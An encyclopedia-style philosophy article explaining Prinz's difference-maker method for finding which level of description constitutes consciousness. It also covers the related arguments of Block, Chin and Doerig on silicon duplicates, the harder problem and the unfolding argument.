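# The Difference-Maker Method for Finding What Consciousness Is Made Of

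## The question: which properties make up consciousness, and at what level

The difference-maker method is a procedure for finding out what makes up consciousness. The philosopher Jesse Prinz named and examined it in 2003. A person who sees a colour or feels a pain is at once someone who notices and reacts, a system that processes information, a network of nerve cells, and a set of chemical reactions. Scientists can describe the experience in any of these terms. The method uses experiments to try to determine which of them picks out the properties that make up the experience, but philosophers disagree about whether any experiment could do this.

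### Phenomenal consciousness

The word "consciousness" has more than one meaning. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, called it a "mongrel concept" and distinguished two of those meanings. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, such as the taste of coffee, the hurt of a burn or the look of red. Nagel wrote in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) that a creature is conscious exactly when there is "something that it is like" to be it. He explains in a footnote that the phrase refers to how things are for the subject itself, not to what they resemble. A zoologist could learn in full detail how bats navigate by echolocation and still be unable to conceive how it is for the bat.

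Block concedes that he cannot define phenomenal consciousness without circularity. One can offer rough synonyms, such as "experience", and examples, such as seeing, hearing, smelling and having pains, but the listener may take the term to mean something closely related instead. Block's second kind of consciousness, access consciousness, is the availability of a mental content for reasoning and for the rational control of speech and action. The two kinds normally occur together. For example, someone who sees a red light has an experience of red and can also mention the light, reason about it and stop for it.

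Block uses blindsight to illustrate how people confuse experience with access. Patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet some of them reliably guess whether a line shown there is vertical or horizontal. They do not spontaneously use this information in reasoning or action. Several writers concluded that the function of experience must be to make information available for such use. Block replied that the patients lack both experience and access in the blind area, so the case cannot show that the lack of experience is what prevents them from using the information. His distinction matters for all research that relies on what people say about their experiences, because people use access when they report.

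### Constitution, cause, effect and correlate

Asking what makes up an experience is different from asking what causes it. When a microwave oven heats a bowl of soup, its radiation causes the soup to become hot, and a burnt tongue is an effect of the heat. The oven's lamp stays on while the soup heats, so it correlates with the heating but contributes almost nothing to it. The heat itself consists in the motion of the soup's molecules, whose average kinetic energy constitutes the temperature.

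Craver, in *Levels*, takes the soup example from an old cookbook that apparently mistook constitution for causation. The cookbook says that the excited molecules rub against one another and heat the soup by friction, but once the molecules are moving faster, the soup is already hotter. Craver makes the same point about the heart, whose chambers do not cause the heartbeat by moving, since their coordinated movement is the heartbeat. On most accounts, a cause is distinct from its effect and comes before it, while a constituent is neither distinct from what it constitutes nor prior to it. Some philosophers prefer to speak of identity in such cases, and hold that temperature simply is mean kinetic energy.

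A constitutive property of consciousness is part of what consciousness consists in. Neuroscientists mostly look for the neural correlates of consciousness, which they commonly define as the smallest set of neural events that together suffice for a particular experience. Miller (2014), in *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness*, argues that they ultimately want to know what constitutes consciousness, and that correlation does not establish this. His main example is binocular rivalry. When an experimenter shows a different image to each eye, the viewer's perception switches back and forth between the two, although neither image changes. Activity in many parts of the brain changes with the perception. Some of this activity may help cause the experience, and some may result from it. Only the rest would constitute the experience, and recordings do not show which activity is which.

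Even the smallest set of correlates sufficient for an experience could differ from the set that makes it up. Miller compares the experience to a standing Jenga tower and its correlates to the blocks, which players remove until the tower falls. Suppose a scientist could disable correlates one at a time and stop just before the experience disappeared. The remaining correlates might include some that the experience depends on but does not consist in, and the scientist might have disabled constituents that had duplicates among the remaining ones.

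### One event at four levels

Suppose a driver sees a traffic light turn red and says to her passenger, "It's red." At the *psychological* level, she notices the light, recognises it as a signal to stop, and decides to brake and to speak. This description comes closest to mentioning her experience, but we can give it using only what she notices, believes and does.

At the *computational* level, her visual system starts with the responses to long, medium and short wavelengths in each small patch of the image. It subtracts the medium response from the long one, gets a large positive value, corrects for the overall lighting, and assigns a colour to a location. Further steps match the result against stored signals and select a response.

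At the *neural* level, cone cells in the retina that are most sensitive to long wavelengths respond more strongly than their neighbours. They drive retinal ganglion cells, which fire faster and send impulses through the thalamus to the visual cortex. Activity there influences other brain regions, including those that control the foot and the voice.

At the *molecular* level, a photon strikes a bent molecule of retinal inside a cone cell, and the molecule straightens. The protein around it changes shape and sets off a chain of reactions that closes channels in the cell's membrane. Fewer positive ions flow in, the voltage across the membrane shifts, and the cell releases less of its chemical transmitter.

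All four accounts describe the same few hundred milliseconds in the same driver. Four is just a convenient number of accounts to use. Chin, like Prinz, points out in *Artificial Consciousness* that there are multiple psychological levels and multiple computational levels, because either kind of description can be coarser or finer.

### Three meanings of "level"

Scientists and philosophers rank very different things by level, and Craver recommends asking what they are ranking and what relation puts one item above another. Three answers to these questions matter for consciousness.

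Levels can be kinds of description. The vision scientist David Marr, in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, held that the nervous system needs to be understood at four nearly independent levels: the nature of a computation, the algorithm that carries it out, the mechanisms to which the algorithm is committed, and the hardware. He later used three: computation, algorithm and hardware. A cash register, for example, computes addition, which suits the task because a bill should come to the same total in whatever order the goods arrive. Its algorithm is to add digits from right to left and carry, and its hardware is wires and transistors. A child with a pencil can follow the same algorithm using different equipment. Each description applies to the whole register, so moving from hardware to computation does not mean moving to a larger object.

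Levels can also be defined by wholes and their parts. In what Craver calls levels of mechanisms, one item is below another only if it is a part that contributes to what the whole does. When a rat learns a maze, its hippocampus forms a map of the place. Changes in the synapses between cells in the hippocampus help to form the map, and receptor molecules at the synapses contribute to those changes. These levels are local to a mechanism, so a cell in the hippocampus is below the hippocampus but neither above nor below a kidney. A whole can also do things that no single part can. Craver (2015), in *Mechanisms and Emergence*, gives the example of a lawnmower, which can mow grass although its spark plug can't. He accepts that there is no uniquely correct count of the levels in a mechanism. Eronen (2015), in *Levels of Organization*, goes further and argues that the account of mechanistic levels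 is "fundamentally problematic".

The third relation holds between a role and its realizer. A role is a pattern of causes and effects, and a realizer is the physical mechanism that fills it. *On Multiple Realization* (2017), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, compares minds with watches. Something is a watch because it keeps time, whether it uses a spring or a quartz crystal. Block's example is a computer that runs on water. An electrical computer with the same organisation needs no water, but the water in the first machine still has a function, which current performs in the second.

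These senses partly overlap. Craver reads Marr's levels as levels of realization, since the hardware realizes the algorithm and, in the right context, the algorithm realizes the computation. The relation between part and whole is different. A single ion channel does not realize the firing of a neuron; at most, all the relevant parts do so together, when organised and interacting. In the driver's case, moving from the computation to the neurons takes us from a role to its realizer, while moving from a neuron to one of its channels takes us from a whole to a part. "A change at the molecular level" can therefore mean either replacing one component or rebuilding the entire mechanism out of different material.

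Prinz's own theory of consciousness uses the word "level" in a further sense. In the National Humanities Center's *Does Consciousness Outstrip Sensation?* (2010), he places visual consciousness at the "intermediate level" of vision, which is one stage in a causal sequence. The brain first detects local features, then represents whole objects from a particular viewpoint, and then recognizes objects abstractly, such as a rose as a rose from any angle. The second of these stages is the intermediate level. Scientists can describe it at both the neural and the computational level, so it does not compete with either.

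### Supervenience

Philosophers call the dependence of higher levels on lower ones supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another when two things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. Brian McLaughlin and Karen Bennett, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), imagine a forger who copies an El Greco in every microphysical detail. Her copy must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes as the original, so the arrangement supervenes on the microphysical properties. The copy's price can differ, because price depends on facts outside the canvas. In cases like this the dependence runs one way. Changing the arrangement requires changing the paint, but a restorer could replace some molecules without changing the arrangement.

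Nearly everyone accepts that the mental supervenes on the physical in some sense. McLaughlin and Bennett include even dualists, who hold that the mind is non-physical. People disagree about how strong this supervenience is: whether only the laws of nature rule out a zombie (a physical duplicate of a conscious person that has no experience), or whether a zombie is impossible under any laws.

That agreement leaves the level open, because "the physical" includes everything from molecules upwards. If experience supervenes on the computational level, two beings that carry out the same computations have the same experience, whatever they are made of. If it supervenes only on something finer, they could carry out the same computations and have different experiences.

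Supervenience is a pattern in which properties vary together. It doesn't explain why they do, so it doesn't amount to constitution either. An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a circle, whose area and radius supervene on each other even though they can't each be what fixes the other. Someone who established that experience supervenes on a certain level would still have to show that experience consists in the properties at that level.

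### Multiple realizability

Supervenience allows different lower-level arrangements to go with the same higher-level property. Philosophers call a property multiply realizable when relevantly different mechanisms can realize it. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives memory as an example. People remember with the hippocampus and bees with their mushroom bodies, which are very different structures, and silicon implants might one day support memory too. He contrasts this with water, since something is water if and only if it is H2O.

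Hilary Putnam introduced the idea to the philosophy of mind in 1967, as an objection to the theory that sensations are identical with brain processes. He argued that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be hungry or in pain, but their brains differ so much that they are unlikely to share a single kind of brain state. The comparison with software gave the argument much of its appeal, since the same copying command runs on many kinds of hardware.

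The biological evidence is less clear-cut. In one well-known experiment, researchers redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex, and the animals could still see to some extent. Two kinds of tissue seemed to perform the same function. Sceptics answered that the rewired ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, so the function was not quite the same, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex, so the tissue was not entirely different either.

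Memory is also an easier case than experience, because we naturally define memory by what it does, so anything that does the same thing is memory. It is far less obvious that a role defines the look of red the way timekeeping defines a watch. Experience might instead be like water, which has one underlying makeup. Anyone who assumes either comparison at the outset takes a side on which level matters.

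### What depends on the answer

The level of the properties that make up consciousness determines which beings can be conscious. Chin writes that research could show that coarse psychological properties are sufficient for consciousness, or that finer neural ones are necessary too. If a being made of silicon matched a person's organisation at the psychological and computational levels, computational functionalism would imply that it has experiences, because on that view carrying out the right computations is sufficient for consciousness. Biological naturalism, the family of views on which some biological property is necessary, would imply that it has none unless silicon can supply that property.

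Nagel wrote of robots that behave like people but experience nothing, though he allowed that they might be impossible. Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* treats whether machines can have experiences as a practical question. AI systems might have rich experiences within five to thirty years, or experience might require intricate biological processes that silicon chips could never replicate.

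Animals raise the same issue. An octopus shows many of the reactions that people take as signs of pain, but its nervous system is laid out very differently from a mammal's. If the properties that make up pain are psychological, the layout doesn't matter as long as the octopus has those properties. If they belong to particular mammalian circuits, the octopus doesn't feel pain, despite its reactions. If pain requires a particular molecular makeup, even an animal with the right circuits could lack it, if its nerve cells used a different chemistry.

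## How the method works, step by step

Prinz introduced the method in *Level-Headed Mysterianism and Artificial Experience* (2003). He first outlines a theory of how consciousness arises in people and describes the processes involved at several levels. He then presents the method as a way to test which of those levels matter.

### The candidates

In *A Neurofunctional Theory of Consciousness*, Prinz (2005) begins with ordinary experience and then moves to the brain. He divides the work into three problems: what we are conscious of, where in the brain consciousness arises, and how certain states become conscious.

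At the psychological level, Prinz holds that we are conscious of what we perceive from a point of view. "We cannot have a conscious experience of a view from nowhere", as Chin quotes him. Someone who looks at a chair sees it from the front or the side and at some distance. Her perception becomes conscious when she attends to the chair in a way that lets her use the perception to deliberate and to control her actions deliberately. She can then respond flexibly, where a simpler animal would respond by reflex. Prinz was disinclined to attribute experience to clams or insects because he thought they could neither deliberate nor attend selectively.

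He then mapped each part of this description onto the computational and neural levels.

| Level | What the person experiences | Attention | Deliberate control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | A perception from a vantage point | Attending to something | Deliberating and acting on purpose |
| Computational | An intermediate-level representation | A filter that passes representations to the next stage | Working memory |
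| Neural | Activity in perceptual centres of the temporal cortex | Activity in attentional centres of the parietal cortex | Activity in working-memory centres of the frontal cortex |

Prinz chose the intermediate stage of vision because representations there are coherent and still preserve a viewpoint. In his essay for the National Humanities Center, he credits the idea to Ray Jackendoff. Working memory is a short-term store whose contents can also be manipulated, as when someone repeats a telephone number backwards. The three groups of brain areas form a circuit, and Prinz's 2012 theory added a condition on the rhythm of neural firing in it.

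Working memory also has a description at all three levels, so the match between levels is less neat than it looks in the table. *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness* (Chin, 2015) explains how Prinz adapted these levels from Marr. At the psychological level, working memory is a "temporary storage faculty with some executive capacities". At the level of algorithms, it is a set of rules, representations and operations, which might determine how many digits it can hold and how it refreshes them. At the level of implementation, it is a set of physical events in the nervous system.

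Prinz called his theory "neurofunctional" because it identifies human consciousness with the combination of a role and the neural mechanisms that fill it. In a healthy person the role and the mechanisms occur together, so the theory could be right about people without settling whether experience consists in the role, the mechanisms or both. Prinz called this the problem of levels. He thought it "far from clear how we should determine which levels matter", and he proposed looking for difference-makers, which are factors such that altering them changes the outcome when other relevant factors stay fixed.

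### The procedure and its rule

The test starts with people whom everyone accepts as conscious, and it has five steps:

1. Choose a level to test, such as the neural level.
2. Change the processes at that level.
3. Hold the processes at the other levels constant.
4. Observe whether the person's conscious behaviour changes, meaning the reports and actions that we take as signs of consciousness.
5. Infer whether properties at the tested level are part of what consciousness consists in.

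Chin describes this as a standard scientific heuristic. Neuroscientists reason similarly when they separate the working parts of a mechanism from the background conditions it operates in. Prinz imagines the most extreme case possible at the neural level, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons with silicon chips while her psychology and algorithms stay the same.

A positive result is a change in conscious behaviour. In *Artificial Consciousness*, Chin takes this result to show that some properties at the tested level are constitutive of consciousness. The earlier thesis says more cautiously that the processes at that level *may* be constitutive. Neither version identifies the properties. If changing a person's neurons altered what she reported, the responsible property could be the timing of their impulses, their chemistry or the pattern of their connections. Finding out which would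 take further tests within the neural level.

A test has a null result when behaviour does not change. The natural counterpart of the rule is that the altered properties are then not constitutive of consciousness. Prinz would not draw this conclusion about neurons, because there "we simply cannot tell whether the transformation makes a difference".

His caution makes sense once we separate two steps in the inference. Let L1 and L2 be the tested level before and after the change, and let R be everything that the experimenter holds constant. Let B be behaviour and E experience, both of which may depend on L and R. A positive result is then

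B(L1, R) ≠ B(L2, R).

The experimenter infers from this that E(L1, R) ≠ E(L2, R), and then concludes that experience partly consists in something at level L. If the result is null, she replaces both "≠" signs with "=" and concludes that experience does not consist in what she changed. She observes only the behaviour, B, so the step from behaviour to experience and the step from experience to constitution each need separate support.

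### An adding machine

The method works well on things simpler than consciousness. Suppose an old adding machine runs on relays, which are switches that an electromagnet opens and closes, and the relays hum while the machine works. An engineer replaces every relay with a transistor, a silent switch with no moving parts. She keeps the task and the rules for adding the same, so the new switches go on and off in the same pattern as the old ones. When she enters 27 + 15, the machine still shows 42, but it no longer hums.

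The same change gave a null result for the adding and a positive result for the hum, so the relays matter to the hum but not to the adding. If she had instead kept the relays but connected them so that the machine no longer carried digits, it would have hummed as before and shown 32. The rule for carrying therefore matters to the adding but not to the hum.

In one sense the relays did matter to the adding, since they did all of it until the engineer took them out. The null result means only that adding doesn't require anything peculiar to relays. Adding in this machine does require parts that can switch, as both relays and transistors can. If she had put in wooden pegs, the machine would have stopped adding. A null result therefore depends on the replacement parts, and it can't be used to judge whether the properties they share with the original parts matter.

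The engineer can reach her two conclusions because she can both read the sum and hear the hum. If she had worked behind soundproof glass, she would have seen the same sums after the swap but could not have told whether the hum had stopped, because the machine displays the same figures with or without it.

Someone testing for consciousness in another person is in a similar position, since she can observe what the person says and does but not the person's experience. Unchanged behaviour is good evidence that experience has survived if experience is like the adding, but if it is like the hum, it could have stopped without any sign.

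### What the inference assumes

An experimenter who follows the procedure assumes that the levels are distinct, that she can change one without changing the others, that behaviour tracks consciousness, and that whatever makes a difference to consciousness is part of what consciousness is made of.

Prinz himself saw problems with treating levels as distinct. He divided each of his three levels further, which left "scores of levels to choose from", and he knew of no established method for telling one from the next. He also didn't expect the levels of a brain to line up perfectly with those of an inorganic device. He imagined creatures with our psychological profile whose working memory had a different storage capacity. Such a creature and a person have the same psychology if we say only that both can keep a few things in mind for a short time, but not if we also specify how many. The instruction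 to hold the psychological level constant is therefore incomplete until the experimenter says how finely she is describing that level.

Chin expects that real surgeons could preserve the coarser processes more easily than the finer ones, which would make even a positive result harder to interpret. If a patient with some artificial neurons began to describe colours differently, the cause could be the loss of a biological property or a small computational difference that the surgeons had failed to prevent.

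Changing one level alone has to be technically possible, and the laws of nature have to allow it. Prinz's example assumes both, and whether anyone could do it in a real brain is a separate question.

The assumption about behaviour already causes difficulty in psychology experiments. Prinz believed that attention was necessary for human consciousness, and said he had reached this view by "using something like the method of difference-makers but applied at a single level". His evidence came from Arien Mack and Irvin Rock, who gave people a demanding visual task and then briefly showed them something unexpected. Many participants said they had not seen it. Mack and Rock called this inattentional blindness and took it as a sign that conscious perception requires attention. In the method's terms, the reports changed when attention changed, so attention made a difference.

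Block doubted that the reports show a lack of experience. People can report only what they have attended to and have access to, so a participant who experienced the object without attending to it would also say that she had seen nothing. He suggested that the experiments might reveal "inattentional inaccessibility" instead of blindness. He had also described someone deep in conversation who suddenly realises that a drill has been running outside for some time. If the person heard the drill all along, she seems to have experienced it without attending to it.

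Prinz replied that the person had been partly attending to the drill, whereas Mack and Rock's task used up attention more completely. He added that he was taking the participants at their word, but granted that a sceptic had "some wiggle room". In 2005 he was less firm about a related experiment, in which many viewers failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit. He wrote that these viewers might have consciously seen the gorilla without categorising it, but that it was "equally possible" that they had not consciously seen it at all.

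Chin concludes that neither side can apply the method here without begging the question, because they disagree about what counts as a measure of consciousness. The reports can establish that attention matters to experience only for someone who already accepts that people don't experience what they don't report. This limitation is serious because it arises even in an experiment with ordinary people, an ordinary task and no exotic surgery.

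Finally, a factor can make a difference to something without being part of it. If the engineer unplugs the adding machine, both the sums and the hum stop, but the power cord isn't part of either. Requiring the other levels to stay constant prevents some mistakes of this kind. Cutting off the brain's oxygen would silence a person, but it would also halt her computations and her thinking, so it wouldn't test the molecular level alone. The requirement doesn't help distinguish causes from constituents within a level, as in the dispute about attention.

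Prinz also relies on this distinction in *Is Consciousness Embodied?*, where he considers the proposal that the environment is literally part of visual experience. The environment certainly makes a difference, since what we see changes with the scene. Prinz accepts that it can affect experience causally but denies that it is a constituent of experience. He points out that people still have experiences in dreams, and that people floating in sensory deprivation chambers report visual hallucinations that their surroundings do not determine.

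Philosophers such as Alva Noë, who think the environment helps constitute ordinary perception, answer that hallucinating is a different kind of state from perceiving. Prinz finds this hard to believe because people so often mistake hallucinations for reality. Whoever is right, Prinz's argument depends on three claims: that changing the scene changes the experience, that experience sometimes continues without the supposed constituent, and that those experiences are of the same kind as ordinary ones.

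Even a sound inference to constitution would leave open how the neural property is related to the experience. Prinz uses "constitution" broadly, so a neural property could count as constitutive because it is identical with the experience, because it realizes the experience, or because it is one component among many. Which relation holds affects what other beings could experience. If the experience is identical with the neural property, nothing can have the experience without that property, but if the property only realizes the experience, something else might realize it too.

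### Why Prinz saw no other way

Prinz wrote that the method "seems to be the only way to find out what levels matter". Observation alone can't easily show which levels matter because they normally change together. When a person keeps a telephone number in mind, a scanner may record activity in her frontal cortex while she is remembering and her brain is carrying out the operations of working memory. If she reports an experience whenever the activity occurs, her report correlates equally well with all three. To find out which of them matter, a researcher would have to change one without changing the others.

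Prinz expected the solution to the mind-body problem to be an identity between experience and some property of the brain. As Chin explains his view, it makes no sense to ask how one side of an identity produces the other. No further mechanism connects the two, so neuroscientists also can't settle the level by searching the brain more closely for one.

Scientists usually accept an identity because it explains a great deal, and Prinz agreed with this standard. He thought that looking for the best explanation of what people do could justify us in attributing minds to others, but he was less confident about using it to decide which level to identify with consciousness. He argued that we don't know enough about what consciousness causes to know which behaviour could occur without it.

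Chin objects that Prinz never really defends the claim that there is no other way. Prinz says only that there "seems" to be none, and he doesn't show why an inference to the best explanation, or some method nobody has thought of yet, must fail. He also can't blame the limits of the human mind, as the philosopher Colin McGinn does, because he says the difficulty has little to do with them. On Chin's view, Prinz has shown that we don't currently know how to find the right level, which is much weaker than showing that we never could.

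Chin argues that simplicity, the most obvious alternative, also gives no reason to prefer one level to the other. If we identify consciousness with a biological structure, we still have to mention the more abstract organisation that people share with a silicon duplicate to explain why the duplicate would behave like a person. If we identify consciousness with that organisation instead, we still have to mention the biology to explain how people come to have it. Both accounts need both structures, so neither is simpler.

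## The agnostic position: a test that cannot detect the difference

Prinz doubted that his own method could settle whether biology matters to consciousness. Even if scientific theories of consciousness succeeded by their own standards, he wrote, "we must remain agnostic about artificial experience". His reason was the silicon chip case, in which the method fails even though the experimenter makes no mistakes.

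### Prinz's silicon duplicate

Suppose the surgeons have replaced every neuron in a woman's brain while preserving her psychology and computations. She is now what Prinz, quoted by Chin, calls a "functional duplicate of a normal person with a normal brain".

If she steps on a nail, signals from her foot reach the chips, which process them as her neurons used to. She pulls her foot away, cries out and says it hurts. She gets angry when someone insults her, and she talks about sunsets and the smell of roses as she always did. All of this is expected, because the surgeons set out to preserve everything that produces her behaviour.

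The experimenter now wants to know whether the woman still feels pain. Asking her is useless, since she would say yes whether or not she felt pain. She need not be lying, because the surgeons have also preserved whatever leads her to believe she is in pain.

The experimenter would learn no more by becoming her own subject. She could have chips put into half of her visual cortex and check whether half of her visual field had gone blank. But checking is a psychological process, and the surgeons have held her psychology constant. She would conclude that she saw everything as before, whether or not she did. Functionalists reply that experience could not fade without the person noticing, but they need an argument for this, since the operation can't confirm it.

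### Why the result is fixed in advance

The experimenter is in trouble whether or not she holds the higher levels fixed.

If she does, behaviour can't change. What a person says and does is part of her psychology, so a surgeon who alters a report has failed to keep the psychological level constant. The null result was therefore certain before the operation began. In terms of probability,

P(null result | biology matters) = P(null result | biology does not matter) = 1.

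Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable on the first than on the second. The result of this operation is equally probable on both, so someone who thought beforehand that biology probably matters should be just as confident of it afterwards. Repeating the operation on a thousand patients wouldn't help, since each result would also be equally probable on both hypotheses.

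If an experimenter lets the higher levels change, the patient's behaviour can change too, but the experimenter can't tell why. Suppose the chips respond a few milliseconds late, and the patient says that burns feel duller than they used to. A defender of biology can blame the loss of living tissue, while a functionalist can blame the delay, which altered the computation. The surgeons could correct the timing. If the patient's reports then returned to normal, she would be a perfect duplicate again, and her behaviour would tell them nothing about her experience. If she still said that burns felt duller, something else must still differ in how signals from her skin lead to her words, and the functionalist could blame that instead.

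Describing the higher levels more coarsely doesn't solve the problem. The surgeons might promise to preserve only the fact that burns hurt and that the patient avoids them. She could then describe the pain differently, but that would be a finer psychological difference, caused by how her brain processes the signals. The functionalist need only say that experience depends on this finer organisation.

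The argument assumes that a perfect duplicate is possible and that behaviour is the only evidence of experience. Some defenders of biology reject the first assumption because they deny that silicon could do a neuron's work at all. As for the second, someone who had a separate way to detect experience could learn something from testing the duplicate, just as the engineer with the adding machine could hear whether the hum had stopped.

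### Block's harder problem

In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, Block (2002) reached a similar conclusion without any surgery. His example is Commander Data, the humanlike android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Block supposes that Data's states have the same causes and effects as ours, as far as we know them through common sense. For example, damage puts him in a state that makes him moan.

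Data can differ from us in everything else. For example, psychologists have found that the stronger a stimulus is, the more it has to change before people notice. This law isn't part of common sense, so Data doesn't have to obey it. Prinz's duplicate resembles us more closely than Data does, since it also carries out our computations.

What philosophers call the hard problem of consciousness is to explain why the neural basis of an experience is the basis of that experience, instead of a different one or none. Someone who had never thought about other people could still raise it about herself. Block's "harder problem" is about other beings, and he leads up to it in four steps:

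1. We have no reason to think that a being like Data is impossible.
2. Data's similarity to us is a reason to think that he is conscious, but we could discover something that cancels this reason.
3. The fact that he is made differently does not, on its own, justify the belief that he lacks experience.
4. We have no conception of anything that would justify a belief either way.

Block supports the second step with an example. Suppose we found that Data's equivalent of pain is a state that, in people, regulates the pituitary gland without any experience. Data would behave as before, but we would have less reason to think that he felt pain. Block then stipulates that Data has no such mechanism, so there is no evidence of this kind against his being conscious.

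The fourth step is a premise that he hopes readers will find obvious by the time they reach it. He calls Data's consciousness "meta-inaccessible", a term he owes to the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin. This means that we don't know whether Data is conscious and, unlike a detective who has no suspects, we don't know what kind of evidence would help us find out.

One objection is that similar effects have similar causes. Experience helps to produce our behaviour, so it presumably helps to produce Data's. Block replies with his example of a computer that runs on water. Water helps to produce that computer's answers, but we can't infer that an electrical computer giving the same answers contains water. Likewise, experience could help to produce behaviour in people while something else plays that role in Data.

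Brian McLaughlin objected from the other side that physical makeup counts for more than function when we judge whether others are conscious. We are confident that a paralysed person with Alzheimer's disease has sensations, although she functions very differently from us, but a robot that behaved exactly like a baby would give us little reason to think it felt anything. Block agreed that shared makeup is a large part of why we attribute experience to other people, but not that it is the whole reason. Data might behave as we do because he has experiences like ours, even if their physical basis is different.

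#### Why a theory of consciousness might not help

Perhaps scientists could find out what consciousness is in people and then check whether Data has it. Block points out that they would have to justify the identity they propose by showing what it explains. For example, the identity of water with H2O explains why ice floats. As water freezes, its molecules form an open lattice that is less dense than the liquid.

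If Data is conscious and consciousness is physical, then he must share with us some physical or functional property that could be consciousness. The first of Block's two candidates is the property of having either our kind of brain state or Data's kind of electronic state. But scientists avoid such either-or identities when the two processes are fundamentally different. Water forms a lattice when it freezes, while molten glass hardens without forming one. Scientists therefore say that glass hardens in a different way from water, not that freezing is "forming a lattice or hardening like glass".

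The other candidate is the commonsense organisation that Data shares with us. On this view, pain is the state that damage causes and that makes us moan. Block imagines psychologists finding that pain also makes sounds seem higher in pitch. Identifying pain with this state would help explain the moaning but not the change in pitch, and it is hard to see why the effects of pain that happen to be common knowledge should need a different kind of explanation from the others.

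Block argues that we can't see how anyone could come to know that either proposal is true, but he doesn't conclude that either is false. He therefore thinks that people who believe consciousness is real and has a scientific nature are in an uncomfortable position. The only kind of physical theory they can see how to support is based on a deep property that Data lacks, yet they have no evidence that Data lacks experience.

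Laws of experience run into the same difficulty. When people judge how intense a sensation is, their judgments follow a power law:

perceived intensity = k × (stimulus intensity)^n,

where k is a constant and the exponent n depends on the sense involved. If n were 0.5 for brightness, a light would need four times the energy to look twice as bright. Suppose that Data's judgments follow some other law. Before we could count this against him, we would have to know whether the power law is a law of experience in general or only of the way that human nervous systems produce it. To know that, we would have to know whether beings who break the law have experiences, and Data is such a being.

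According to Block, the difficulty arises because the science of consciousness has to start from humans and from animals with similar nervous systems. He thinks the difficulty may not be permanent, since an explanation of human consciousness might one day include concepts that apply to any creature, whatever it is made of.

Block also thinks science could settle some questions about physical differences. In one hypothetical case, a virus replaces the DNA in an adult's cells with no noticeable effect on her consciousness. If scientists partly understood why a certain rhythm of brain activity was the basis of human consciousness, and found that the new DNA left this rhythm intact, he would accept that creatures with our brain mechanisms and different DNA are conscious.

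This concession matters because the virus experiment is a difference-maker test with a null result. If null results never counted as evidence, nobody could rule out that experience depends on DNA or blood type. Agnostics therefore need to explain why their doubts apply to silicon but not to every physical difference between people. Block can accept the virus result because scientists would have independent reasons to think that the virus had not changed the important mechanism. They would have no such reasons with silicon, since the surgeons replace every biological candidate for that mechanism at once. Block's explanation depends on how much scientists understand about the mechanism, and that could change.

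### The unfolding argument

The same reasoning applies to differences in wiring. In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) used it against what they call causal structure theories, according to which a system is conscious if its parts interact in the right way.

One such theory is recurrent processing theory. When someone looks at a picture, signals first sweep forward from lower visual areas to higher ones. According to the theory, this sweep is unconscious, and experience begins only when signals return to the lower areas. Another is integrated information theory (IIT), which measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ (phi) that depends on how the parts of a system affect one another. Φ is zero in any purely feedforward network, where signals never loop back, so according to IIT such a network is never conscious, whatever it does.

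A small example shows how a network with a loop can match one without a loop. Suppose the task is to report whether a light flashed at any of three moments. Let x(t) be 1 if the light flashed at moment t and 0 if it didn't.

The recurrent network has one unit, which feeds its output back to itself. Its state starts at s(0) = 0 and then follows the rule

s(t) = max(x(t), s(t − 1)).

The unit switches on at the first flash and stays on. If the only flash comes at the second moment, the unit's states are 0, 1, 1, and the network reports a flash.

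The feedforward network has three units in a row:

h1 = x(1), h2 = max(x(2), h1), h3 = max(x(3), h2).

Each unit acts once and passes its result to the next, so no signal returns to a unit it has left. For the same flash, the three units take the values 0, 1, 1, and this network also reports a flash. The two networks give the same report for all eight possible sequences of flashes and gaps. Both report "no flash" only when the light stays off throughout.

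For a hundred moments, the recurrent network would still need only one unit, but the feedforward one would need a hundred. Doerig and colleagues think that brains are recurrent because a feedforward network usually needs many more neurons to do the same work, and the brain has to fit inside a skull.

Doerig and colleagues rely on mathematical proofs that both feedforward and recurrent networks, given enough units, can approximate any relation between inputs and outputs as closely as one likes. In principle, surgeons could replace the part of the brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that receives and sends the same nerve impulses. The patient would still say she could hear the rain, but according to a causal structure theory, her experience of sound would have changed or disappeared. Doerig and colleagues also describe how to build a network that reports seeing a cat when,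 according to IIT, it is smelling ham.

Their argument has four premises. First, scientists rely on physical measurements based on people's reports. Second, every recurrent system has feedforward equivalents, and every feedforward system has recurrent ones. Third, no experiment can distinguish equivalent systems except by measuring what happens inside them. Fourth, researchers can't assume in advance that some internal activity indicates consciousness, because they are trying to find out which activity does. From these premises, they conclude that causal structure theories are either false or outside science. If supporters of these theories accept that the patient with the implant still hears, the theories are false, and if supporters deny it, no experiment could support the theories.

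Doerig and colleagues conclude that scientists should explain consciousness by what it does, not by how the brain does it. They say their argument does not apply to theories about functions, because a feedforward network can carry out the same functions. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many different processes. A feedforward network could do this by copying the information from layer to layer, so that other processes could use it at any stage.

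Prinz started from the same kind of case but concluded only that we can't tell whether the duplicate is conscious. Functionalism follows only if we also assume that consciousness can't depend on anything that reports fail to reveal. That may be a sensible rule for choosing which theories to work on, but it doesn't show that the rejected theories are false. Without the rule, the implant gives us as much reason to be agnostic about wiring as Prinz's chips give us to be agnostic about neurons.

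#### Replies from defenders of integrated information theory

Defenders of IIT objected to this rule. *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, summarises their reply. They think the argument assumes a behaviourist and functionalist outlook. They also think it is fair to use what we know about the inside of a human being when comparing humans with an unfamiliar system, because each of us knows that we are conscious and scientists can examine our brains.

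Other critics reject the premise that internal activity cannot count as evidence of experience. If brain measurements can count, researchers can tell the recurrent system from the feedforward one, and the argument fails. But researchers would first need a reason to treat loops as the sign of experience, because the people who supplied the evidence all have neurons, blood and a metabolism as well as loops.

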